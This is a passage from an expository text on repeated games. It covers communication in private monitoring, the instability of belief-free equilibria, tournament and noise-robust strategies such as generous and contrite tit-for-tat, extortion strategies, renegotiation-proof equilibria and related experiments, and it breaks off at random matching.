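Players who can talk can create a public record by reporting their private signals. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved folk theorems for games with such public reports. Reports don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them, so players need a reason to be honest. Both proofs remove the incentive to lie by making each player's future payoff independent of his own reports. If player 1 reports a signal suggesting that player 2 deviated, player 2's future payoff falls but player 1's stays the same.

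For this to work, other players' signals must show who deviated. According to *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024), Kandori and Matsushima's conditions require that, for any pair of players, the remaining players can detect a deviation by either one and tell statistically which of the two deviated. This requires at least three players.

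Players can also delay their reports. Suppose that in the running game, each player reports only every second round and the other is punished only if both signals about her were bad. One defection raises the probability of punishment from 0.0025 to 0.0475. To deter it, the punishment must reduce her payoff by the equivalent of about 22 today. Even if she always cooperates, she runs a 0.25% risk of that loss every two rounds, which lowers her payoff by about 0.03 per round. That is half of what she loses under the 0.383 strategy, so very patient players could get about 1.97. With a public signal, delay helped only if an outsider held back the information, but independent private signals make the outsider unnecessary because each player already holds evidence about the other that the other cannot see.

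*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players in a network who see only their neighbours' actions, without noise, and can send messages only to groups of their neighbours. Under the usual assumption that the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has a non-empty interior, a folk theorem holds for every choice of payoffs exactly when the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if any single player is removed. A ring of players qualifies, but a line or a star doesn't. The player at the centre of a star, for example, could suppress or falsify all news passing between the others. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown that the condition is necessary, and Benso proves that it is sufficient.

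When a player deviates, the neighbours pass on the deviator's name and the date. Players might invent a deviation, because those who carry out a punishment are rewarded afterwards. Each message therefore carries a random number. A neighbour who catches a lie passes on its number so that the others can identify the false message. In a ring of five players, the protocol takes fourteen rounds before the punishment begins.

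### Would players really follow these strategies?

In the 0.383 equilibrium, a player who sees a bad signal is indifferent between punishing and not punishing. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows how easily this kind of equilibrium breaks down. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is a best response to itself and, against any other best response to it, does strictly better than that other strategy does against itself. A small group of newcomers using the other strategy then cannot spread.

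Suppose everyone in a large population uses the 0.383 strategy, and a few newcomers always defect. The newcomers average 1.944 against the incumbents, the same as the incumbents average against each other. But newcomers get 1 against each other, while incumbents average about 0.53 against newcomers. The newcomers therefore do better overall and take over the population. Permanent defection is evolutionarily stable, so cooperation does not return.

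Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma this happens to every belief-free equilibrium other than permanent defection, sometimes through a chain of several invasions. It also happens to the equilibria that Bhaskar and Obara constructed. Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi found in 2013 that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the signals. Together, the two results suggest that permanent defection is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma that withstands small changes in both the signals and the players' behaviour.

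Belief-free equilibria also fit poorly with at least one experiment. In the running game at δ = 0.9, players should punish a bad signal with probability 0.93 if signals are 80% accurate, but only 0.62 if they are 95% accurate, because more accurate signals make a given punishment more effective. In an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, cited by Heller, people instead retaliated more severely when signals were more accurate.

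Another objection concerns the randomising. John Harsanyi defended mixed strategies in 1973 by arguing that people only appear to randomise, because small changes in their payoffs that others can't see tip them towards one action or the other. But in the 0.383 equilibrium, a player has to cooperate more often after a good signal than after a bad one, although after either signal both actions give him the same payoff. A small private bonus for cooperating would lead him to cooperate after either signal. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris proved in 2008 that players with such private payoff changes cannot reproduce Ely and Välimäki's equilibrium if they remember only one round.

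Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, turns this into a general result. At any discount factor, the players can do nothing but play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round if three assumptions hold:

- Small random shocks change each player's payoffs in every round.
- There are infinitely many possible signals, and they shade into one another, so that no dividing line separates signals that lead to clearly different beliefs.
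- In every round, each player sorts all possible histories into finitely many categories and treats those in the same category alike.

With the shocks, a player's probability of cooperating can't jump as his beliefs change. But he uses finitely many categories, with one probability for each, so the probability can change only by jumping. Since the possible beliefs have no gaps, the probability must be the same for all of them, and his behaviour doesn't depend on what he has seen.

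Pęski shows that the result fails if any one of these assumptions is dropped. The result does not apply to the running game, which has two signals, and monitoring with independent errors of the kind Matsushima studied never meets the second assumption. Still, it casts doubt on the folk theorems in settings where information is rich and people simplify it. Pai, Roth and Ullman, in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion for signals that barely change when one player deviates, which is common in large groups. At a fixed discount factor, players who see such signals play close to a stage-game equilibrium in every round.

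The best reply to these objections is to let players communicate. Heller notes that in equilibria like Compte's and Kandori and Matsushima's, players strictly prefer the right actions and are indifferent only about their reports, so newcomers who lie do no better than the incumbents. Heller leaves open whether anything besides communication can sustain stable cooperation when errors are independent. If nothing else can, firms that monitor each other under these conditions would have to communicate to collude, which would matter for antitrust law.

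McLean and colleagues also remove the indifference about reports. In their uniformly strict equilibria, a player loses at least a fixed amount η from any deviation in action or message that affects anyone's payoff. They prove a folk theorem for these equilibria under weaker conditions than Kandori and Matsushima's. The conditions apply to the messages of all players together. Since strict incentives rule out randomising, the lower limit on payoffs is the pure-action minmax. A player held to that minmax must lose at least η by not playing his best reply. The running game meets this condition for any η up to 1, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1.

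Strict incentives to report honestly also require some correlation between the signals. If the errors in the running example are independent, player 1 expects the same report from player 2 whether his own signal was good or bad. A message that maximizes his expected payoff after a good signal therefore also does so after a bad one, so he can't strictly prefer the truth in both cases.

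## How forgiving should a strategy be when mistakes happen?

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that chose at random, and the program with the highest average payoff won. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second 63. Anatol Rapoport won both with tit-for-tat.

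Axelrod concluded that a good strategy never defects first, retaliates when the other player defects, forgives afterwards, does not try to outscore the other player and is easy to understand. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore anyone in a single match, because it defects only after the other player has. It won Axelrod's tournaments by doing fairly well against almost everybody.

The ranking in Axelrod's second tournament depended on chance and on who entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program won 31%. Borufsen's program resembles tit-for-tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had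 won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated 75% of the time.

When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of all moves at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead and fell behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In an error-free tournament of 272 programs, strategies that computers had optimised by training took most of the top places, and Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. Winning a tournament also doesn't show that a strategy is an equilibrium, because players who all use it might still want to switch.

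### Retaliation that does not pay

In the running example, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. Suppose one of them defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat. The other copies the defection a round later, the first copies that, and they continue taking turns defecting. The deviator gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, a discounted average of 3/(1 + δ). This is no better than the 2 from cooperating if δ ≥ 1/2, and defecting forever is no better at those values either.

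If the player who has just suffered the defection retaliates, she starts the same cycle with a 3, so she also averages 3/(1 + δ). If she cooperates instead, both players return to cooperation and she gets 2 in every round. She is willing to retaliate only if 3/(1 + δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≤ 1/2. Tit-for-tat is therefore subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2, where players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history. At any higher δ, the threat of retaliation deters defection, but a player who had to carry it out would do better to forgive.

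### What one mistake does

Mistakes make this flaw a practical problem. In an error of execution, a player takes an action he didn't intend, and both players see what he did. In an error of perception, a player misreads the other's action, as with the private signals of the last section, and neither player knows it has happened.

Either kind starts the cycle of alternating defections between two tit-for-tat players. A second error may end it, or turn it into permanent mutual defection until a third one comes along. To find the long-run average, note that player 1's move in round one determines player 2's in round two, which determines player 1's in round three, and so on. The other moves form a second chain of this kind. An error flips every later move in its chain. After many rounds, the number of flips is as likely to be odd as even, so each player cooperates half the time, independently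 of the other. All four outcomes are then equally common, and each player averages

(2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5,

the same as if they tossed coins.

The error rate affects only how quickly this happens. If 1% of moves go wrong, the expected payoff per round falls halfway, to 1.75, after about 34 rounds. Players who discount heavily lose little. With 1% errors, the average payoff is about 1.92 at δ = 0.9, but only 1.66 at δ = 0.99.

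### Three repairs

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and also forgives each defection with some probability g. Per Molander studied rules of this kind in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that generosity did well in simulated evolution. Too much of it invites exploitation. In the running game, a defection gains 1 now and costs 2 in the next round if the other retaliates, so it does not pay as long as

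2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1.

The highest safe level of forgiveness is 1 − 1/(2δ), which approaches 1/2 as players become more patient. With Axelrod's payoffs, the corresponding limit is 1/3.

If g is below the limit, a player does best by always cooperating, so again he would rather not retaliate after the other defects. Two generous players are in equilibrium only if g is exactly at the limit, where both are indifferent. With perception errors, this is the belief-free equilibrium of the last section. Setting g to 0 gives tit-for-tat, which is in equilibrium only when δ is 1/2.

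Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed and Robert Boyd analysed in 1989, keeps track of who is at fault. Both players start in good standing, and a player defects only if he is in good standing and the other is not. A player loses good standing by defecting when the rule requires cooperation, and regains it by cooperating once. If player 1 defects by mistake, he cooperates in the next round while player 2 defects, and then both cooperate again. Each gets 3 in one of those two rounds and 0 in the other.

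In the running game this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ of at least 1/2. The player who retaliates gets 3, so she is glad to do it. The player at fault gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting again, but that would only postpone the return to cooperation. (A penance of this kind also helps when players can renegotiate their punishments.)

Contrition depends on the players agreeing about who was at fault. If player 2 misreads a cooperative move as a defection, she retaliates and believes she is justified. Player 1 sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. Neither feels contrite, so both behave like tit-for-tat players.

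The third repair, win-stay lose-shift, became prominent through a 1993 paper by Nowak and Sigmund. A player repeats his last action if it brought one of the two higher payoffs and switches otherwise. He therefore cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round. After a single error of either kind, both players defect once and then return to cooperation.

That one round of mutual defection is also the only punishment for cheating, and in the running game it is never enough to deter it. Someone who always defects against this strategy alternates between 3 and 1, averaging slightly above 2, while the victim alternates between 0 and 1. Axelrod's payoffs have the same problem. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the strategy deters cheating only when δ is at least 1/(b/c − 1). This threshold is 1 in the running game, where b/c = 2,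 but falls to 1/3 when b/c = 4.

The table gives the long-run average payoff in the running game when two players use the same strategy and 1% of moves or observations are wrong. The generous players forgive 49% of defections, which is the most they can safely forgive at that error rate.

| | Execution errors | Perception errors | Subgame perfect without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.50 | 1.50 | Only at δ = 1/2 |
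| **Generous tit-for-tat** | 1.98 | 1.99 | Only if g = 1 − 1/(2δ) |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 1.98 | 1.50 | For δ ≥ 1/2 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 1.97 | 1.97 | Never |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three repairs under execution errors, using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. They found that generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players who had, because it restores cooperation quickly without leaving a player open to exploitation. They did not find win-stay lose-shift robust. Against a permanent defector, a contrite player gets 0 once and 1 in every later round, while a generous player who forgives half of all defections averages only 0.5.

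### Extortion and generosity

A player can also use the probability of retaliation to decide how the gains from cooperation are split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies because they derived them by setting a determinant to zero.

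The running game needs no determinants. A player's average payoff there is 1, plus 2 times the share of rounds in which the other cooperates, minus the share in which he cooperates himself. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after player 2 has cooperated, and never after she has defected. If she cooperates in a share y of all rounds, he cooperates in a share 5y/7. Their gains over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are then

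player 1: 2y − 5y/7 = 9y/7

player 2: 10y/7 − y = 3y/7.

He gains three times as much as she does for every y. Her best response is to always cooperate, which gives her about 1.43 and him about 2.29. A more complicated strategy doesn't help her, because only her overall rate of cooperation matters. In the same way, tit-for-tat makes the two gains equal.

Press and Dyson argue that an opponent who only adjusts her own play to raise her payoff ends up cooperating fully and rewarding the extortioner. If she realises that he might change his strategy, she can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their payoffs, in the hope that he will settle for less.

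The outcome (2.29, 1.43) lies on the edge of the region that the folk theorem allows, but this extortion is not an equilibrium. Once player 2 always cooperates, player 1 would do better by always defecting, so the strategy works only if player 1 is committed to it.

Extortion also does badly in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners increasingly meet one another. Each is set to cooperate less often than its opponent, so both end up with a payoff of 1. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) finds that in large populations extortioners help to break up permanent defection and then give way to more cooperative strategies. They last in very small populations, where outscoring a rival matters more than earning a high payoff. They also succeed when two separate populations play each other and one adapts more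 slowly. In one simulation of hosts and the microbes living inside them, the slow-changing hosts got more than 90% of the gains.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) showed that generous zero-determinant strategies do much better. A player using one accepts a larger share of the loss whenever the two players fall short of full cooperation. Except in very small populations, evolving players spent over 100 times longer near the most robust of these strategies than chance would predict. A strategy is robust if a single newcomer with another strategy is no more likely to take over the population than one whose strategy makes no difference to anyone's payoff.

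In a large population with weak selection, a generous strategy is robust if the player's own loss is at most twice the opponent's. For generous tit-for-tat in the running game, each time the opponent defects, the generous player loses 1 + g on average and the opponent loses 1 − 2g, so g can be at most 1/5. This is much stricter than the limit of 1/2 for a single pair. The most dangerous newcomers defect against the generous residents but cooperate among themselves, and a population that forgives more than a fifth of defections is not robust against them.

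Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In a laboratory study by Hilbe and co-authors, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate opponents as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite and suggests that the earlier participants may have had too little chance to learn.

### How people respond to mistakes

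Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people handle execution errors when they play each other. The 384 participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not whether the other's move was intended. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost, depending on the treatment. The treatment with a ratio of 2 is the running game with its payoffs rescaled.

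At a ratio of 1.5, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium, participants cooperated in 32% of rounds. At a ratio of 2, they cooperated in 49%, although neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium there.

Many participants waited before retaliating. After a partner's first defection, participants kept cooperating 63% of the time at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 4, they did so 66% of the time with the usual errors and 77% when errors were half as frequent, but only 42% when there were none. They returned to cooperation after a punishment less often, in 18% of the relevant rounds at a ratio of 2 and about a third at the higher ratios.

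Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of twenty strategies best explained each treatment. At a ratio of 2, they attributed 46% of play to versions of grim trigger that defect permanently only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection, 17% to permanent defection from the start and only 6% to tit-for-tat. They found no sign of win-stay lose-shift at a ratio of 2, or even at 4, where it is an equilibrium. The twenty strategies did not include contrite tit-for-tat, and games of about eight rounds make it hard to tell long punishments from permanent ones.

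Tolerating a partner's first defection raised expected earnings, though only slightly in the running game's treatment. Against the estimated mix of strategies in that treatment, the more patient of the two grim triggers would have earned 9.02 points per game, tit-for-tat 8.71 and permanent defection 8.53. At a ratio of 4, a strategy that defects only after two defections in a row would have earned 29.67, compared with 21.04 for permanent defection.

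That strategy, called tit-for-two-tats, is not an equilibrium. Without errors, an opponent can defect every other round without being punished, averaging about 2.5 in the running game. Strategies that exploit this leniency would have earned slightly more than any the participants used, but hardly anyone tried them. Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

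### Why no strategy resists every sequence of invaders

Suppose nobody makes mistakes and everyone in a population plays tit-for-tat. A newcomer who always cooperates gets 2, the same as everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that they may even have an advantage, since keeping track of the other player's last move takes effort. At δ = 0.9, a player who always defects gets 3 against unconditional cooperators and 1.2 against tit-for-tat players. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, the defector averages more than 2 and can spread.

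A population of permanent defectors is vulnerable too. Players who defect in the first round and then play tit-for-tat behave just like the defectors around them, so they can also become common by chance. A newcomer who plays tit-for-two-tats gets 0 in the first round against one of these players and 2 in every later round, an average of 1.8, and he averages 0.81 against a permanent defector. He does better than the defectors' payoff of 1 once these tit-for-tat players exceed about 19% of the population.

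Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when players care enough about the future, and Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that randomise. When everyone uses the same pure strategy, many histories never occur. A newcomer who would behave differently only after those histories earns the same as everyone else, so selection cannot remove them. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen showed that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has such a newcomer, whose spread can give a second newcomer an advantage. Populations can therefore move back and forth between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

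Mistakes can protect a strategy from such invasions. If every history sometimes occurs by accident, players who respond differently to one earn different payoffs, so selection can act on them before they become common. Boyd used this argument in 1989 to show that cooperative strategies can be evolutionarily stable when players make errors, but uncooperative strategies can be stable in his model too. Fudenberg and Maskin went further in 1990, showing that evolutionary stability does lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when errors are very rare and strategies have limited complexity.

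## Would players carry out a punishment that hurts them both?

Suppose two players in the running game use grim trigger, and player 1 defects once. Both now expect 1 in every later round, although they could each get 2 by cooperating again. Player 1 proposes that they forget what happened, and player 2 would gain by agreeing. But if player 1 can count on this before he defects, he expects 3 in one round and 2 in all the others, so the threat does not deter him.

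Subgame perfection allows a punishment that hurts both players because it only requires that neither player could gain by abandoning the punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask whether the players could gain by abandoning it together. Economists usually assume that players agree on a good equilibrium before the game starts. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who can reach such an agreement can also reach one after somebody has cheated.

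Shorter punishments have the same problem. Two rounds of mutual defection deter cheating at δ = 0.9, but both players would still rather skip them. The price wars in Green and Porter's cartel model hurt every firm, including those that did nothing wrong.

### Penance

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if what it prescribes after one history never gives both players strictly more than what it prescribes after another. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same condition and called it internal consistency. Grim trigger fails this condition because both players get more from cooperation, (2, 2), than from the punishment, (1, 1). Permanent defection meets it because it prescribes the same play after every history.

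Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that in the prisoner's dilemma only permanent defection would survive. Eric van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that this was wrong, using punishments from which the punisher profits. In the running game, one round is enough:

- Both players cooperate until one of them defects.
- In the next round, the deviator cooperates while the victim defects. Then both cooperate again.
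- If the deviator defects during this penance, he has to start it again. If the victim cooperates instead of defecting, they simply return to cooperation.

On the path of play this is what contrite tit-for-tat does after a mistake. To confirm that it is an equilibrium, there are three incentives to check. A player who defects during normal cooperation gets 3, then 0, then 2 in every later round, so he cooperates if

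2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 2δ².

This rearranges to (2δ − 1)(1 − δ) ≥ 0, which holds for every δ of at least 1/2.

A deviator who accepts his penance gets 0 now and 2 afterwards, an average of 2δ. If he defects instead, he gets 1 now and faces the same penance in the next round. He accepts if

2δ ≥ (1 − δ) + 2δ²,

which gives the same threshold of 1/2. The victim gets 3 and then 2 in every later round, an average of 3 − δ. Cooperating during the penance would give her only 2, so she is glad to punish.

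When the penance begins, the players' average payoffs are therefore (2δ, 3 − δ), or (1.8, 2.1) at δ = 0.9. Player 1 would like to skip the penance and return to (2, 2) at once, but player 2 would then lose 0.1. Neither pair of payoffs is better for both players, so they never agree to switch from one to the other. No other feasible payoffs would make both players better off than the penance does, because (1.8, 2.1) lies on the outer edge of the feasible set, between (0, 3) and (2, 2).

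Penance requires the players to know who defected. In the earlier example with one shared bad signal, they don't know, so any punishment that deters both has to hurt both. Weak renegotiation-proofness forbids such punishments. Without a shared random draw to decide who is punished, the players can never both cooperate in the same round.

### Which games lose cooperation?

Farrell and Maskin give a general test for very patient players. Payoffs (v₁, v₂) are weakly renegotiation-proof if, for each player i, there is a pair of stage-game actions that gives the other player at least her payoff in (v₁, v₂) and gives i less than vᵢ, even if he switches to his best reply to the other's action. To punish i, the players use those actions for some number of rounds and then return to the original plan. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error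 in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The penance equilibrium doesn't depend on that proof, since its incentives can be checked directly.

In the running game, the deviator is always punished by having to cooperate while the victim defects. The deviator's best reply to defection would give him 1, and the victim gets 3, more than in any payoff pair that is individually rational for both. So every feasible pair that gives both players more than 1 survives. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that even the δ needed for mutual cooperation is unchanged.

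In other games, it is not always possible to punish one player without hurting the other. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, with no costs and a price equal to 2 minus total output, so that together they can earn at most 1 per round. If they share this equally, firm 1 can do penance by producing nothing while firm 2 produces one unit and earns 1. Firm 1 could earn at most 1/4 by cheating on its penance, less than its usual 1/2. But if firm 1's agreed share is less than 1/4, firm 2 has to produce more than one unit to hold it below that share, and so earns less than 1. Once firm 1's share is 1/9 or less, no punishment hurts firm 1 without also hurting firm 2.

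Punishing is harder still when the firms choose prices. If firm 2 charges any fixed price that earns it a profit, firm 1 can charge slightly less and earn almost the same profit, so firm 2 has to randomise its price. The firms can then share the full profit only if each gets more than about 0.318 of it.

Cooperation disappears entirely in a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. Patient players could otherwise take turns winning and get 1/2 each. To punish player 1, player 2 has to limit what he can get from his best reply, which is the probability of her most likely choice. Whatever he chooses, only one of her choices beats it, so her own chance of winning is never greater than that probability. Neither player can therefore hold the other's payoff below their own. All continuation payoffs must then be equal,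 so punishment is impossible and the players get the stage equilibrium payoff of 1/3 each.

The next table shows which efficient outcomes very patient players can sustain under three requirements. The last column uses a stricter test, explained below.

| | Subgame perfect | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Strongly renegotiation-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running game** | Both get more than 1 | Both get more than 1 | Both get more than 1 |
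| **Firms choosing output** | Any positive shares | Each gets more than 1/9 | Each gets more than 1/4 |
| **Firms choosing prices** | Any positive shares | Each gets more than 0.318 | None |
| **Stone-paper-scissors variant** | Both get more than 1/3 | None | None |

The last game is an exception. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proved that in almost all finite two-player games, patient players have at least one efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

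Renegotiation can also rule out bad outcomes. In the game of mild and harsh actions, the folk theorem allowed average payoffs as low as 0.1 each. But harshness always hurts the punisher more than it hurts a target who replies well, so no punishment passes the test. The only outcome left is permanent mildness, which gives each player 1.

### Is there a better agreement elsewhere?

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only the parts of a single agreement, so permanent defection satisfies it in the running game even though both players would prefer the penance equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and no other such equilibrium gives both players strictly more at any point. Permanent defection fails this test when δ is at least 1/2, and penance passes because each of its continuations is efficient.

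Such an equilibrium need not exist. For the firms that choose prices, none exists when δ is close to 1, because punishing requires randomised prices, which waste profit, and the firms could always find an alternative that is better for both. Farrell and Maskin also concede that the test may be too strict, since an equilibrium can fail it because of an alternative that is itself not credible. Bernheim and Ray allow players to reject a tempting alternative if that alternative could be undermined in turn, possibly through several steps. With this weaker requirement, a solution always exists.

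David Pearce's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987) instead allows an agreement to include punishments that hurt everyone, provided that every other self-enforcing agreement would need punishments at least as severe. If the players abandoned the punishment for a new agreement, they would need an equally bad threat to enforce the new one. Farrell and Maskin report his finding that, under his definition, the payoff lost to renegotiation shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

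In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) apply a related idea to symmetric games in which the players have equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a low continuation value if another self-enforcing agreement would always give every player more than that, whatever happens in the game.

This reverses the earlier conclusion about penance in the running game. At δ = 0.9, suppose both players respond to a defection by defecting for one round, and for a second round with probability 12.3%. The deviator's continuation value is then about 1.89, just low enough to deter him. No agreement can always keep both players above this value. If both players are to cooperate, at least one of them expects no more than 2, and deterring him requires a value of at most 3 − 1/δ after a defection, which is 1.89. If they never both cooperate, their payoffs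 total at most 3 per round, so at least one of them gets 1.5 or less. The short mutual punishment therefore passes. Penance and grim trigger fail because the deviator could object that they give him only 1.8 and 1, respectively.

The two approaches differ on when players would reject a punishment after a defection. For Farrell and Maskin, a punishment fails if both players want to escape it. For Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, a single player can object, but must propose an agreement that would never treat any player as badly as the punishment does. There is no settled theory of bargaining power to decide between the two approaches. In an earlier version of their 1993 paper, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti give this as a reason for studying symmetric games.

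### What if a player says no?

All these definitions assume that players can renegotiate freely and that a better proposal replaces the old agreement. Both assumptions are open to doubt, especially when the player making the proposal has just broken the old agreement.

Farrell and Maskin discuss how much players' behavior should depend on the past. If it did not depend on the past at all, players could not punish anyone, and cooperation would be impossible. Under subgame perfection, past play can lead to a continuation that is worse for all players. Weak renegotiation-proofness lies in between, since past play can affect who suffers but can't lead to a continuation that is worse for everyone.

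Other models give the original agreement more force. In Peter DeMarzo's model, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, any player can insist on returning to the original agreement at any time. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain all the payoffs in the folk theorem. Geir Asheim found that a player might refuse to forgive because, if both agree to skip a punishment, the other could cheat and then demand a return to the original rules. Under those rules, neither player is to blame, because both departed from the punishment at once.

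Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model how players renegotiate. After each round, one player may be able to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or rejects. If the plan is accepted, both have to carry it out, so the players can't treat all proposals as empty talk. They can still agree in advance to reward a player for rejecting a proposal.

Suppose the players in the running game are in the middle of a punishment worth 1.5 to each, and player 1 proposes to return to (2, 2). If player 2 refuses, they switch to the earlier bargain worth (1.1, 2.45). She refuses because she prefers 2.45 to 2. Player 1 would then get 1.1 instead of 1.5, so he never makes the proposal. Safronov and Strulovici compare player 2's reward for refusing with a reward for reporting a bribe. If player 1 begs her to ignore these rules just once, that counts as another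 proposal, and she again does better by refusing.

When players are patient and can make proposals often, this approach allows many of the payoffs that weak renegotiation-proofness ruled out. In the stone-paper-scissors variant, it allows every feasible payoff pair that gives both players more than 1/3. In the game of mild and harsh actions, (1, 1) remains the only outcome, because no continuation could reward a player for refusing it.

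Farrell and Maskin doubt that their concepts suit games with three or more players, because two players might renegotiate without the third.

### What people do when they can renegotiate

*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) tested the theory in a laboratory game designed to make its prediction as clear as possible. Two players each chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both chose high in the first period, each got 60, but a player who chose medium against high got 114 and the other lost 24. The second period had three equilibria, worth 30, 90 or 120 to each player.

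The players could sustain high prices in the first period only by threatening to play the worst equilibrium after any cheating. A player who cooperated would then get 60 + 120 = 180, and a cheater would get 114 + 30 = 144. But if the players could talk between the periods, they should always agree on the equilibrium worth 120, even after someone had cheated. A cheater would then get 114 + 120 = 234, so cooperation in the first period should disappear.

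The participants were students, matched with a new partner for each game. After ten games without communication, only 4% chose the high price in the first period. In the next games, 64 participants could chat only before the first period, and another 76 could chat both then and between the periods. In the group that could chat only at the start, cooperation declined and then recovered, and 72% chose the high price in the last game. In the group that could also chat between the periods, cooperation was higher and never declined, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

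As the theory predicted, talking weakened punishment. After one player broke an agreement, 65% of victims still chose the high price in the second period if they could talk first, compared with 45% if they couldn't. Breaking an agreement therefore remained profitable. In the fifth and sixth games with the second chat, it raised a player's total payoff by 35 on average, yet cooperation was stable.

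Cooper and Kühn think that verbal reproach replaced the lost punishment. Victims rebuked the cheater in 57% of the conversations after a broken agreement, and cheaters apologised in 48%. A rebuke barely harms the victim, so the players have less to renegotiate than they would in a price war. The experiment did not test this explanation separately, for example by allowing offers but no reproaches.

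A second experiment, *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements*, tested two predictions that economists had drawn from renegotiation-proof equilibria in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, a common model of environmental treaties. The predictions were that more players contribute when contributing is more expensive, and that the number of contributors does not depend on the size of the group. The results gave very little support to either.

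## Can strangers who rarely meet again sustain cooperation?

In the games so far, a player who cheats faces the same partner in the next round. In a large market, he may never meet that partner again. Economists study this case with random matching models, in which a finite, even number N of players form new pairs every round and each pair plays the stage game once. In the standard model, every pairing is equally likely, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

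If players recognise one another, each pair can still play its own grim trigger. But any two of N players meet on average only once every N − 1 rounds. In the running game, a defector gains 1 today and loses 1 each time the pair meets again, so the threat deters defection only if δ ≥ (N − 1)/N. This threshold is 0.9 for ten players and 0.999 for a thousand.

If the players are anonymous, a victim cannot even single out the culprit for punishment when they meet again. Each player sees what the current partner does, but not who the partner is or what happens in other pairs. Since the victim cannot recognize the culprit, she can respond only by changing how she treats everybody.

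### How defection spreads

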